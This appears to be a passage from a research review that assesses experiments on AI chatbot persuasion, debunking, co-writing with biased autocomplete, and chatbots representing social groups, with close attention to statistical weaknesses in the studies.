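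Conversation may help most on topics where a writer can't predict what readers will object to. People may have many different theories about last week's shooting, for example, but the usual objections to genetically modified food or the HPV vaccine are well known, so a good text can answer them in advance. This is a plausible explanation of the pattern, but no experiment here varied only the topic. The health trials also measured intentions, which depend partly on things a chatbot can't change, such as how unpleasant a colonoscopy is.

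Some of the disagreement may only reflect sample size. Hackenburg and colleagues write that their result "contrasts sharply" with that of Argyle and colleagues, but the messages in the American experiments had smaller effects to begin with. If a conversation were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message that shifts attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, its advantage would be about 1.0 to 2.1 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they might well have missed an advantage of the same proportion.

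The models tested are also dated. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chats became 1.59 points more persuasive for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, and they suggest that this increase may help conversation more than static messages. If they are right, chat could have a larger advantage with current models. But better models also write better static messages, and the vaccination and screening trials found no clear advantage for chat even though they used newer models than the American political experiments.

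Researchers could isolate the effect of the exchange by pairing each person who chats with someone who reads the transcript of that chat. Both would see the same facts and arguments in the same words, and the transcript could stay on screen for as long as the chat lasted. Any remaining difference in attitude change would come from taking part, or from getting replies to one's own objections instead of a stranger's. Adding a third group, who read transcripts from people who started with the same objections as they did, would help separate these two explanations.

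## How much of a conversation's effect comes from its facts

A persuasive chatbot gives people facts, but it also has a tone, people may or may not trust it, and they can reply to it. Researchers can test which of these matter by changing one at a time and keeping the rest of the conversation the same. If the effect shrinks when they remove the facts, the facts contributed to it. A friendly tone wasn't necessary if removing it leaves the effect unchanged, although it might still help when the facts are weak.

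Randomly assigning people to a chat with or without facts gives better evidence than a correlation across conversations. If chats with more facts change more minds, the facts may be the cause, or people who give detailed reasons for their views may both draw more facts out of the chatbot and be more open to argument. Random assignment removes that problem, but the chats may still differ in other ways, since a model told to avoid facts has to write something else instead.

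### Eight versions of a debunking chat

*Just the Facts* reports the most thorough use of this method. In the first of its two experiments, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. As in the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, they rated their confidence in an AI's summary of the belief from 0 to 100, here before and after three rounds of chat with GPT-4. In the basic version, the model tried to talk them out of the theory. Each of the other seven changed one thing:

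| Version | What changed | Average fall in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Nothing | 10.9 |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Facts only | The model had to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The model wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Open about its aim | People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
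| Debate | The instructions presented the chat as a debate | 11.9 |
| Vaguer statement | The rated sentence left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Earlier rating | People first rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |

Only the no-facts version clearly weakened the effect, which was 7.2 points smaller than with the basic version (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4). An earlier version of *Just the Facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported a "null effect" without counterevidence, but the current version reports a 3.8-point fall that is significantly different from zero.

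Some of that fall might have happened anyway. The first experiment had no group that discussed an unrelated topic, but the second did, and confidence in that group fell by 1.4 points. Subtracting 1.4 from both results leaves about 2.4 points without facts and 9.5 with them, so roughly three quarters of the effect depended on what the researchers removed. This estimate is loose because, even before the subtraction, the no-facts chat's share of the basic effect was 35% with an interval from 1% to 72%.

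The results for the other versions are less precise than they look, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the basic effect. For example, being open about the AI's aim could have halved the effect without the experiment detecting it.

The no-facts version also removed more than facts. Its instructions ruled out counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations, and GPT-4 used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. The experiment therefore compares reasoned argument with stories and empathy, and doesn't isolate the effect of facts.

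This result may not apply to narrative chatbots, which rely on stories and empathy. Analogies that a model improvises about false beliefs are very different from two weeks of Holly's life. In addition, the outcome was confidence in a factual claim, which evidence bears on more directly than it does on feelings about a group.

The facts-only version's opening messages had far less rapport-building than the basic version's (1.4 standard deviations less), yet it worked about as well. Because people were randomly assigned to a version, this is fairly good evidence that a large effect doesn't require rapport. Two other findings also suggest this, but they are only correlational. Confidence fell more after chats whose first message relied more on evidence, and most people who changed their minds credited the chatbot's facts and logic, though people don't always know why they changed their minds.

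### The supposed speaker

People might accept a chatbot's facts because they see it as neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by having 955 people chat with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific one. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or human-like tone.

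Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. However, the label only implied that the expert was human, and 21% of the expert group suspected an AI in their comments at the end. Another 45% clearly described a human, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was similar when Boissin and colleagues left out the people who suspected an AI.

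A later experiment had a conflicting result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people, most of whom discussed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with Claude Sonnet 4. The model had the same instructions in both debunking groups, but one group believed it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a chat about the fire service, the debunking chats lowered confidence in the theory by 13.8 points when the model was labelled as human and 7.9 points when it was labelled as an AI.

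That 5.9-point gap may be an overestimate. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 182 in that group, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade. With the 87 included, the gap would still be about 4 points if they had changed as much as people in the AI group, but about 1.4 points if they had changed no more than people who talked about the fire service.

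The two experiments also differ in topic and date. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on health, and their participants did see the AI as less neutral than the supposed human. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, describing a chatbot as politically biased made people less likely to find it persuasive, which fits this explanation. The speaker's identity can therefore probably change how persuasive the same arguments are, but it isn't what makes these chats work.

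### More facts or the right facts

Earlier UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues linked a larger number of factual claims to larger changes in political opinion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues came closer to manipulating that number in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their AI normally replied at once with about 294 words. In one condition, they limited its replies to the length and speed of human debaters' replies, about 55 words after a minute and a half.

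The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation by about two thirds, from about 37 to 12. The effect on opinions fell by about 30%, from about 14 points to just under 10. The replies also became slower and shorter, so the missing claims may not fully explain the smaller effect.

At first sight this conflicts with *Just the Facts*, where shorter replies did no harm. But those replies cut the number of claims only from 26 to 18. If opinion change rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the limits on the AI imply a loss of about

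4.2 × ln(26/18) ÷ ln(37/12) ≈ 1.4 points,

which is far too small for *Just the Facts* to have detected.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. This evidence is correlational, but like the earlier UK experiments, it suggests that claims don't have to be true to persuade people.

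Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their data can't show why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, a long list may simply make a case look strong, or a chatbot that makes 37 claims may be more likely to hit on the one that matters to the reader. If the last explanation is right, crediting the facts alone would be misleading, because they would work only when a conversation delivers the relevant ones. Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers behind *Just the Facts*, similarly says in an MIT Sloan article that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs".

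People can believe the same conspiracy theory for very different reasons. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues counted the claims people made in support of several such theories. For the theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the make-up of the American population, 60% of the claims came from just one person each, so no leaflet could answer them all.

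The second experiment in *Just the Facts* shows that relevant facts can substantially lower people's confidence in a theory without a long exchange. It randomly assigned 903 people to a full dialogue with GPT-5.2, a single message from it, or a chat about an unrelated topic. The single message responded to the theory and reasons that the person had written down. Confidence in the theory fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat.

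The single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%), with both measured against the unrelated chat. The dialogue had three AI messages instead of one, so part of any remaining advantage could come from the extra material rather than the back-and-forth.

The experiment shows that most of the effect doesn't need several rounds of conversation. But the single message was based on what each person had written, so the experiment doesn't show that a message written for everyone would have changed people as much. Comparisons with general texts have had mixed results. After the Trump shooting, Costello and colleagues found that people assigned to a debunking chat ended up with weaker conspiracy beliefs than control participants, who either read a general fact sheet or chatted about something else. But in the HPV trial, chatbots that were given each parent's main objection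 did no better than government materials.

A direct test would give everyone the same number of facts about their theory, but only one group would get facts chosen to answer their own reasons for believing it. None of these experiments did that.

### From beliefs about a group to feelings toward it

The debunking experiments described so far measured people's beliefs, specifically their confidence in a claim, but not their attitudes. Rabb and colleagues measured both. They recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk it. The second chatted about working from home. The third also chatted about working from home, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

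The third group could guess what the researchers wanted but got no counterarguments, so including it helps separate real changes in attitude from a wish to give the acceptable answer.

Confidence in the theory fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking chat than after the chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than in the group that got only the AI's verdict. The verdict alone therefore lowered confidence by about 4 points more than the chat about working from home. As in the no-facts version, saying that a theory is false reduced confidence in it, but much less than arguing against it did.

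The debunking chat greatly changed a belief about Jews but hardly changed average feelings toward them. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings improved by 0.95 points compared with the unrelated chat (confidence interval −0.6 to 2.5).

As planned, Rabb and colleagues looked separately at the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews (below 50). In this group, the debunking chat improved feelings by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated chat (d = 0.45). It also improved them by 6.1 points more than the verdict alone did, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the gain. The group made up 22% of the sample, so its 7.3-point gain would raise the overall average by 1.6 points even if nobody else changed. The actual average gain was smaller, so there is no sign of a benefit among the rest, many of whom had less room to improve.

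This is good evidence that a factual conversation can improve attitudes among people who dislike a group, but weaker evidence that correcting the belief caused the improvement. Claude may have mentioned things that made people more sympathetic to Jews whether or not they gave up the theory, and the researchers did not test the effect of these separately.

It is also unclear whether the better feelings lasted. When 896 of the participants answered again about five weeks later, people from the debunking group still believed less in the theories. But among participants who had started with unfavourable views, feelings toward Jews no longer differed significantly between the groups. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the improvement remained, but they based this on how each person's immediate change related to their later change, not on a direct comparison of the groups.

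### From attitudes to behaviour

Facts may also be less useful for getting people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, pig welfare and asylum seekers' right to work. A signature counted only if the person submitted their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive chats raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with an unrelated chat.

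The researchers varied the models' instructions. In the first experiment, telling the model to use information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. The second experiment tested eight strategies, and the one based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the weakest at producing signatures.

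Every strategy raised signing by at least 16.2 points. Presenting facts had no advantage over strategies such as helping people plan when and how to act (21.2 points) or letting the model combine all the approaches (23.7 points).

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how much they had learned. Average reported learning was strongly correlated with the effect on support for the petition, both across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (r = 0.87) and across the eight strategies of the second (r = 0.85). Its correlations with signing the petition were −0.15 and −0.16.

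These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison of instructions because each condition counts as only one data point. With eight points, a correlation of −0.16 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 0.6. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, so random error could easily hide a relationship. The results provide no evidence that learning leads to action, but they don't rule it out.

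The split may be partly because attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Someone can sign because a chatbot asked at the right moment, without changing their view. Similarly, a person who already thinks well of people with depression may still need a prompt to visit a depressed friend.

Facts about what an action achieves may be more useful than facts about the issue. In a fundraising experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, an AI explained what donations to Save the Children accomplish. People who talked to it gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had an unrelated chat. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence. The experiment had no AI chat without those facts, so it can't show how much the facts contributed. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the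 fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment than most items on a social distance scale, such as trusting someone with one's children.

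## Whether writing and working with AI changes attitudes

In the persuasion experiments, a chatbot supplied arguments and people read or answered them. People who write something with an AI produce some of the arguments themselves, which is closer to cooperation. Someone who writes an essay about school exams with an AI might come to favour exams, think better of AI, or behave differently toward the next person they work with. Most of the good evidence is about attitudes to the topic of the writing.

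### Writing with a biased autocomplete

Autocomplete suggestions appear when the writer pauses, who can accept one by pressing a key or ignore it and keep typing.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 autocomplete with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

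In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable autocomplete said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical autocomplete had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). The autocomplete changed what people wrote (d = 0.5) more than it changed their opinions, so some of them apparently wrote things they did not come to believe.

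Everyone in that experiment who read the AI's arguments also wrote with it, so the arguments alone could have changed their opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, adds a group that read the arguments without writing with the AI. It reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes how the experiments worked in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

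In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another had an autocomplete that favoured testing and offered about 24 words at a time. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the autocomplete. The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the group that wrote without help. The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list, though Dolan does not say by how much.

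This is one of the closest tests so far of producing something with an AI against reading its output. The people who read the list also wrote an essay, so the effort of writing can't explain the difference. In the four-cell table, the autocomplete group corresponds to A, the list group to B and the group without help to D. The study had no group for C, which would have used a neutral autocomplete.

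But the groups differed in more than joint writing. The list came before the essay, while the suggestions appeared throughout it, closer to the final survey. The suggestions also continued whatever the person had just written, so they may have been more relevant than a general list. To separate the effect of joint writing from those of timing and relevance, researchers could show people the same suggestions at the same moments without letting them accept any.

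About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too, so using the AI's words doesn't seem to be necessary for a shift. Since these people chose not to accept any, they may have differed from the rest of the group from the start. In the 2023 experiment, people who probably disagreed with the AI accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted none would have started further from the AI's position, and a simple comparison with the control group would understate how far they moved.

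The second experiment measured people's attitudes weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could calculate how much those attitudes changed. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of those who used a biased autocomplete, which now ran on GPT-4, shifted toward its position, while the control group's attitudes did not change.

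### Why warnings did not help

Most people did not notice the AI's bias or its influence on them. When Jakesch and colleagues asked whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", only 10% of those whose views matched the AI's said no, as did only 30% of those whose views differed. In the later experiments, most people also called the AI balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the AI's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in their attitudes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

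By contrast, describing a chatbot as politically biased has made it less persuasive in conversation. The difference may arise because people in a conversation can see which arguments are the chatbot's and discount them, while someone who has worked a suggestion into their own paragraph may no longer think of it as the AI's.

A larger study of AI writing assistance also found that warnings made no difference, though it measured which text people would accept as their own, not their attitudes. In the main experiment of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political issues and then edited an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. They left the AI's text unchanged 77% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Yet readers rated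 the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when the paragraphs were AI-assisted. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such distortions changed neither how often people edited the text nor how often they preferred it.

### Self-persuasion

The usual explanation for these shifts is self-persuasion, the idea that arguments people produce or develop themselves change their minds more than arguments they receive from others. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, gave Dolan three versions of it:

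- **Cognitive dissonance:** people notice a gap between what they wrote and what they think, and change their stated attitude to close it.
- **Self-perception:** people infer what they think from what they wrote, much as an observer would.
- **Biased scanning:** writing on one side brings that side's arguments to mind, so they are easier to recall when the survey comes.

The experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart. Attitudes also shifted among people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions, but this does not establish that biased scanning was the cause. Their essays contained none of the AI's words, but the suggestions could still have influenced what they wrote.

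In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) show how writing with AI can change attitudes. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased autocomplete, then played back each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Many said that a suggestion appeared while they were still working out what to say, and that they began judging it instead. One said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Some who rejected a suggestion went on to argue against it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

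Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a subject, such as loneliness or staying in touch with friends, had about four times the odds of mentioning it. When the researchers counted only words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

Those figures overstate the AI's influence if the autocomplete was continuing ideas people had already started writing about, since someone who has begun a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the two biased versions avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People with the critical version wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable version wrote more about global connections.

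The writers also felt in control throughout, because they could delete any text they had accepted. Theories of self-persuasion predict more influence when people feel they are choosing freely, so this feeling may partly explain why autocomplete influences them.

### Accepting suggestions is not the same as cooperating

One could object that none of this is cooperation, because people and the AI had no common goal. In the autocomplete experiments, people wanted to express their own opinion, while the researchers had set up the AI to promote a particular one. People also didn't seem to treat the AI as a partner. Jakesch and colleagues presented it as a tool, and participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

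I think the objection is right about what the experiments measured.

 They are evidence that writing with an AI can change attitudes more than reading its arguments, but not that a shared goal adds anything.

A system called the As-If Machine comes closer to a common goal because the person and the AI write a story together. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (*The As-If Machine*, 2026) tested it on 1,007 people with a story about cuts to science funding and on 894 people with one about a cyberattack on satellites. The AI wrote an opening based on details of each person's life, such as one in which a specialist appointment is 14 months away because of the cuts. The person then continued the story with help from autocomplete. The AI mostly supplied concrete detail, and the person supplied feelings and point of view.

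Other participants read an expert's story on the same issue (B) or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity (C). As in the Holly experiment, there was no group D. These were the advantages of co-writing about the issue (A), in standard deviations:

| Issue and outcome | Over reading the expert story (A − B) | Over unrelated co-writing (A − C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
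| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The satellite result is a large advantage over reading, but the expert stories people read had almost no effect themselves. Compared with unrelated writing, they changed policy attitudes by −0.06 and 0.13 standard deviations (calculated by subtracting one column from the other). The content also differed. The expert story on science funding was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, while the co-writers imagined their own care being delayed. The experiments did not include a personalised story that people only read, which might have done as well as co-writing.

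It is also unclear why attitudes changed so much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on a less polarising issue, but they also replaced the two attitude questions with seven new ones. Making a risk feel closer is evidently not enough to change attitudes. In the science funding experiment, the risk felt 0.80 standard deviations closer than it did after unrelated writing, but attitudes hardly differed.

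### Arguing for and against one's own view

If self-persuasion is powerful, people should change most when they have to argue against their own view. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 527 Americans in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. Most participants argued with a GPT-5.1 chatbot about a political issue, such as voting by post. Some defended their own view and others had to defend the opposite one. The chatbot always took the other side, so when people argued against their own view, the chatbot defended it.

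The main outcome was how much more favourably people rated those who agreed with them on the issue than those who disagreed. This gap shrank more among people who defended their own view than among people who argued against their own (d = 0.21), and the defenders' opinions on the issue also moved further toward the other side (d = 0.20). Hearing the AI's arguments against their view apparently changed people's attitudes more than inventing such arguments did, at least right after the session.

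This result doesn't clearly count against self-persuasion, because people who argued against their own view with the AI also heard a fluent case for that view. Among people who argued against their own view, those who wrote an essay alone reported understanding the other side better than those who argued with the AI (d = 0.53), but only 58 people in the whole experiment wrote essays, so comparisons with them are imprecise. About 17% of those told to argue against their own view with the AI didn't do so, which probably weakened the task's effect.

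Zhu and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot tried to win a debate or looked for common ground in a discussion. This tests the effect of a cooperative goal more directly than the autocomplete experiments do, because everyone talked with an AI that disagreed with them. Among people who argued against their own view, the discussion narrowed the gap in ratings more than the debate did (d = 0.26, p = 0.021). Among those who defended their own view, the debate narrowed it slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

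The researchers compared debate and discussion separately for each kind of task. This can't establish an interaction, so it doesn't show that cooperation helps only people who argue against themselves. They also made many comparisons without adjusting the p-values. The result justifies a larger experiment on cooperative tone but isn't firm evidence that it works.

Two weeks later, people who had argued against their own view described themselves as slightly more inclined to see things from others' perspectives. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's own arguments may take time to influence them. The finding was exploratory, and only 10 people from the essay groups were available for comparison.

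A chatbot may change people's opinions more by opposing them than by agreeing with them. In the 83-person experiment by Song, Yang and colleagues, participants prepared for a discussion about whether economic growth helps the environment. Their stated position changed in 59% of cases when the chatbot opposed it, 31% when the chatbot gave both sides and 33% when it agreed.

Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant. The paper's summary table also lists the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots as significant, but a chi-square test on the reported counts gives about p = 0.06 for that comparison. The measure was also unstable, since a third of people changed position after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, and some people may have changed position just because they thought about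 the question for longer.

### What people think of the AI afterwards

Working with an AI may change what people think of the AI itself. In an early experiment, *Human AI collaboration in a cooperative game setting* (Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020), 164 people played a cooperative word association game. Those who believed that their partner was human found it more likeable, intelligent and creative, and felt more rapport with it, than those who believed it was an AI. They did not win more often or finish in fewer turns.

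The experiment shows that a label can change how people judge a partner after the same kind of game. Everyone played, so it doesn't show whether playing together changed attitudes to AI. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that little was known about whether cooperation itself changes attitudes. Students in their study rated Holly as more intelligent after summarising passages with her than after only reading the passages.

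More recent results are less negative about AI partners. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a game in which each member of a group decided how much to contribute to a shared pot. Afterwards, they rated groups with a supposed AI member about as fair and trustworthy as all-human groups, although they saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate. AI has improved a great deal since 2020, but the two experiments used different games, so they can't show that attitudes have changed over time.

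A workplace experiment shows how easily a change in attitudes can be misread. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who all had the same AI assistant. Half worked in pairs under a strict procedure for using it together, then had training that presented AI as a "thought partner". The others used it as they liked and had ordinary software training. Beliefs about AI improved more in the group that had the "thought partner" training.

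But those beliefs were first surveyed after the pair task, which had gone badly for that group. Technical and scheduling problems kept 77 people from meeting their partner, and only 37 used the AI together as planned. Farach and colleagues conclude that the improvement was probably a recovery from this bad start. Also, one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

People can come to think better of an AI without working on a task with it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who talked to an AI about their feelings found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. They were also more likely than people who had talked to a human stranger to choose an AI for their next such conversation. But people who talked to a stranger also found their partner less judgmental than expected (d = 1.02), so part of the improvement may come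 from low expectations of any unfamiliar partner.

### Whether working with AI affects how people treat each other

A change in how people treat others after working with an AI is called a spillover. Pisch, Undorf and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality*, looked for one in a laboratory experiment with 158 people. Participants solved a difficult language task with either a human or an assistant based on a large language model. The researchers then measured prosociality, or willingness to benefit others, using dictator games and implicit association tests. In a dictator game, a person decides how much of a sum of money to give someone else. Implicit association tests infer attitudes from how quickly people sort words into categories.

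Women, but not men, were less prosocial after working with the AI. Pisch and colleagues link this to women's lower trust that the assistant meant well.

A result like this needs a lot of caution. If half the sample were women and the researchers split them evenly between the two kinds of partner, each group had about 40 women. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would then extend about 0.44 standard deviations either way. Testing men and women separately on two measures also raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 19%, if the four tests are independent.

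The claim that only women were affected is even harder to support, because it requires a test of the interaction, which is the effect on women minus the effect on men. With four groups of about 40, the standard error of that difference is √(4/40), or about 0.32 standard deviations. An experiment of this size could reliably detect the difference only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which would be remarkable after a single task. The explanation about trust relies on data from the same small group of women, and the researchers did not assign trust at random. The finding is best treated as a hypothesis for a larger experiment in which the comparison between men and women is planned in advance.

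Even if the difference is real, it may have arisen because working with a person made people more generous, rather than because working with an AI made them less generous. The experiment compared an AI partner with a human one, and a group that worked alone would have shown which explanation was right. *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, a study of advice in bargaining games, found that advice from an AI and from a human both increased prosocial behaviour, but human advice increased it more. Without the group that got no advice, AI advice could have looked harmful.

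Spillover can also affect how people talk. In the experiment by Song, Yang and colleagues, participants prepared with a chatbot and then discussed the same topic with a person who followed a script and disagreed with them at first. Those whose chatbot had always agreed with them expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with the person, compared with 31% for those whose chatbot had always opposed them. The difference was significant, but the test treated every exchange as independent, the same weakness as in the count of empathic messages to Holly. The group with a balanced chatbot expressed agreement in 39% of exchanges and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Because every participant had used a chatbot, it is unclear whether the agreeable one made people more agreeable or the opposing one made them less so.

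## Chatbots that speak for another social group

Holly, the chatbot in Song and colleagues' experiment, played one student with depression. A chatbot can also speak for a whole group, telling people what Republicans think about pollution or what Chinese students want from a dormitory. Talking with such a chatbot is closer to the contact Allport had in mind than talking with a persuasive chatbot, because people exchange views with a stand-in for members of an outgroup. Accuracy also matters more, since people may take what it says as fact about the group.

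### How a chatbot comes to represent a group

The simplest way to make a chatbot speak for a group is to give it a short instruction. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) began theirs with "You are an american consumer who identifies as a democrat", or the same sentence with "republican". They then asked the model to answer honestly and talk like a normal person. They did not tell it what Democrats or Republicans believe, so its portrayal of each party came from its training data.

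The other method is to give the model what real members of the group have said. GroupEnvoy, which Hata and colleagues built on Google's Gemini, speaks for three Chinese students at Japanese universities. The students wrote about themselves, drafted plans to prevent friction between Chinese and Japanese students in a dormitory, and agreed on a joint plan. Hata and colleagues put all of this, including the transcript of their discussion, into the chatbot's instructions.

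The instructions also told GroupEnvoy to say when it was guessing beyond what the students had discussed, and not to endorse proposals that contradicted their views. It could speak for the three students as a group or cite one student's experience.

Two of the three Chinese students GroupEnvoy spoke for later checked its 30 messages. One judged that 29 repeated what the group had said or fitted its views, and the other judged that 28 did. In the rest, GroupEnvoy mixed up details of the students' lives or made claims with no basis in the discussion. This is good evidence that the chatbot represented those students accurately, but three people's views can't show what Chinese students in Japan generally think.

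### Planning dormitory rules with Chinese students' views

Hata and colleagues tested whether talking with the chatbot GroupEnvoy improves attitudes more than reading the material it is based on. They randomly assigned 18 Japanese students to six small groups, and 17 took part. Each group planned the same imaginary dormitory in a way that both Japanese and Chinese students could accept.

The groups first worked alone for 30 minutes. For the next 30 minutes, three groups discussed their plan with GroupEnvoy while one member typed for everyone. The other three groups had a document of the Chinese students' introductions, plans and discussion. All six then had ten minutes to finish.

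The students rated themselves before and after on scales from 1 to 7. Intergroup anxiety is how nervous they felt about dealing with Chinese students, and perspective-taking is how well they felt they understood those students' view of the world. These are five of the eight measures:

| Measure | Chatbot (9 people) | Document (8 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intergroup anxiety | 5.30 to 4.13 (−1.17) | 4.40 to 4.06 (−0.34) |
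| Perspective-taking | 2.54 to 4.06 (+1.52) | 3.81 to 4.63 (+0.82) |
| Attitude to Chinese students | 4.67 to 5.36 (+0.69) | 4.75 to 5.00 (+0.25) |
| Attitude to Chinese people in general | 3.92 to 4.53 (+0.61) | 4.50 to 5.03 (+0.53) |
| Intention to have contact with Chinese students | 4.81 to 5.52 (+0.71) | 4.92 to 5.62 (+0.70) |

Across all 17 students, seven of the eight measures improved significantly. The exception was empathy, which rose slightly. No group-by-time effect was significant.

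The chatbot's advantage looks largest for anxiety and perspective-taking, but those are also the measures on which its users started worse than the document readers. They began 0.9 points more anxious and ended almost level. On perspective-taking, they began 1.27 points lower and were still behind at the end. Regression to the mean could produce some of this apparent advantage, as it could for Fong and Mak's websites.

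Hata and colleagues suggest that the differences missed significance because the sample was small, not because the chatbot had no advantage. The data are consistent with either explanation. For anxiety, the chatbot's advantage over the document was 1.17 − 0.34 = 0.83 points. The reported F of 2.81 implies a standard error of 0.83 ÷ √2.81, or about 0.5, so the 95% confidence interval for that advantage runs from −0.2 to 1.9 points.

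Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the 17 students as independent. They spent over an hour in discussion with one another, so one persuasive or hostile member could have moved a whole group. A cautious analysis would compare the three chatbot groups with the three document groups. There are 20 ways to assign six groups evenly to the two conditions, and in 2 of them the three most improved groups would all be in the same condition by chance. So even if every chatbot group had improved more than every document group, a two-sided test based only on the order of the six groups would have given a p-value of 0.10, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

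Students in both conditions cooperated with one another on a plan meant to suit both nationalities, so the experiment also doesn't compare cooperation with its absence. The Chinese students' views were relevant to that plan whether they came from a chatbot or on paper. The conditions differed in whether the Japanese students also felt they were cooperating with the Chinese side. All nine chatbot users felt this, but only one of the eight readers clearly did. No large effect of that feeling on attitudes showed up, but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed.

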